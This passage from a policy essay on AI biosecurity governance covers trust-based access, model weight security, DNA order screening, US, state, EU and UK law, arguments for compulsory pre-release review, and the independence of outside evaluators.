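Strict filters also hinder legitimate scientists, so companies have begun to give more access to people whose identity they have checked. OpenAI reserved GPT-5.6's most sensitive biological abilities for trusted users, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It also applies trust-based access to its life-science model, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. In August, Owens reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)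 that the company did not offer the general public protein design and some other research abilities in its most capable model.

A company that checks users has to judge people rather than questions. A careful identity check should reveal a user's institution and location, which gave away several of the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases. But it can't confirm what a person intends, so a respected researcher with bad intentions would pass.

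Access limits and safeguards fail if somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who has them can run a private copy and remove the safeguards. RAND has published a scale of five security levels for weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Google DeepMind recommends a level slightly above the second for models that cross its chemical and biological threshold. It argues that the people who would gain most from such a model have limited resources and are unlikely to be able to break into Google.

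Anthropic thinks models able to help develop new weapons would probably need security close to RAND's fourth level, because well-funded groups would want them and might be able to steal them. The two recommendations are consistent because they concern different thieves. But Google DeepMind's framework has a single threshold, with no higher step for new weapons, so it doesn't specify in advance when security would need to rise.

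Protecting a model's weights from theft serves no purpose once they are public. Google DeepMind allows for this by accepting lower security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Releasing weights is irreversible, so it should require more evidence than an ordinary release.

### Checking DNA orders

Most researchers buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with lists of sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Worrying results from assessments of AI models have strengthened the case for checking more orders, and checking them more carefully, although an assessment can't directly change an order at a DNA company.

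Unlike anything an AI developer can do, screening orders for physical materials works whichever model the customer used. Banning someone from Claude doesn't stop them from using a private copy of Kimi K3, but they may still have to order physical materials. The forecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected mandatory screening to cut the risk sharply if developers also protected their models better, but their answers don't show how much screening would reduce the risk alone.

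Screening rules are patchy. The US government's 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screen, and an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise it. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. A company that screens carefully bears costs that a careless competitor avoids, and Anthropic describes much the same problem among AI developers.

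### What the law requires

In the United States, the federal government tests models by agreement with developers, but it can still have considerable influence. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities. At their request, it first released the models to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with the government. A company that depends on official goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse.

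State law goes further. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their assessments when they release a model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and explicitly covers expert-level help with biological and chemical weapons. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

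California requires a developer to write and disclose its own framework. The state can fine the developer for breaking its promises or misleading the public, but no official has to approve a model. Most of Tom Inglesby's complaint about the lack of national requirements therefore still applies.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the model weights and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out how companies can comply. Signatories must always assess chemical and biological risks, and must normally bring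 in independent evaluators. The Act does not require companies to obtain a licence before releasing a model.

The United Kingdom has the best-funded public testing institute of the three but has relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. Its AI Security Institute can tell a company about a problem and publish its findings, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay a launch.

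Companies are adding these duties to their existing processes. When OpenAI (2026) announced in May how it would meet the Californian and European rules, it kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats California's "catastrophic" risks and the EU's "systemic" ones as a single category. This is efficient, and it also reflects how legislators borrowed the industry's idea of a good assessment. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a basis for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

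The Californian and European laws mostly do not cover specialised biological tools, which are the kind of AI that developers assess least. Many of these tools are far too small to reach California's computing threshold, and the European duties concern general-purpose models.

### Should review be compulsory?

Some of the best arguments for compulsory review come from the companies. Anthropic writes that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough. Google DeepMind says its protections reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones. If both are right, voluntary testing is fundamentally flawed because the developers most likely to cause trouble can skip it. Compulsory review would also take the decision away from people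 with a financial interest in the outcome.

Cost is a serious objection for small developers but a weak one for large ones. OpenAI could easily afford a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which would be ruinous for many university groups. Anthropic suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary work and letting one analysis cover a category of models. The government would also have to pay. The American testing centre's budget is small, and a reviewer with too few specialists could delay harmless models for months or approve dangerous ones.

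Secrecy is a harder problem. A reviewer needs to see the most sensitive results, and each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. The public would then have to trust a decision whose reasons it couldn't read. But the present system is already secret. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards summarizes a longer internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. A government reviewer with a security clearance could at least read the full report and would have no stake in the launch.

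Owens describes RAND's proposal for nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, which include protecting some of the tools and datasets behind recent medical advances. Scientists worry about how such measures would affect their work, and Owens points out that restrictions could slow research. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND work, told Owens that biological data are open because people use them "for discovery and saving lives". She proposes tiers of access that would let legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse and keep the rest open to everyone. She also said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, which is a reason to design careful rules now instead of drastic ones after a disaster.

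Compulsory review in one country also wouldn't cover a model that a foreign company has already put online. This weakens the case for compulsory review but doesn't defeat it, because the most capable models still come from a few American companies, and a delay before others catch up gives governments time to improve screening and vaccines.

Compulsory review makes most sense for the largest general-purpose models, because their few developers are rich and already do most of the assessment it would require. For academic design tools, it would hinder research more, and reviewers would have few accepted tests to rely on. A rule tied to specific abilities, like RAND's if-then proposal, would suit those tools better than reviewing them all.

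### Evaluators who need the company's permission

An outside evaluator is useful only if it can report bad news. SecureBio chose its own methods for GPT-6.2 Astra and published an unflattering finding, which is good evidence of independence in practice. But OpenAI decided whether SecureBio could test the model, which versions it saw and how long it had. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio thanked OpenAI for the opportunity and said it looked forward to more work with developers. That is ordinary politeness, but it also reflects SecureBio's dependence on developers for access. An evaluator that embarrassed a company too badly might not be allowed to test its next model.

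Transparency standards make it easier to spot this kind of pressure. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, and reviews its own work against that standard in its full technical report. Under STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, reports of results should include enough detail for readers to judge what a test measured. Readers of any outside assessment should want to know who paid for it, which versions the evaluators had, how long they had them, and whether the company could change or block the report.

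An evaluator can follow every rule and state openly that it had 18 days, but disclosure doesn't give it more time. A legal right to test models would help more, as would paying evaluators from a common fund instead of with money from the company under review. Anthropic's policy is a partial step in this direction. It invites outside experts to review the company's risk reports and describes the ideal reviewer as credible, candid and disinterested, but Anthropic still chooses the reviewer.
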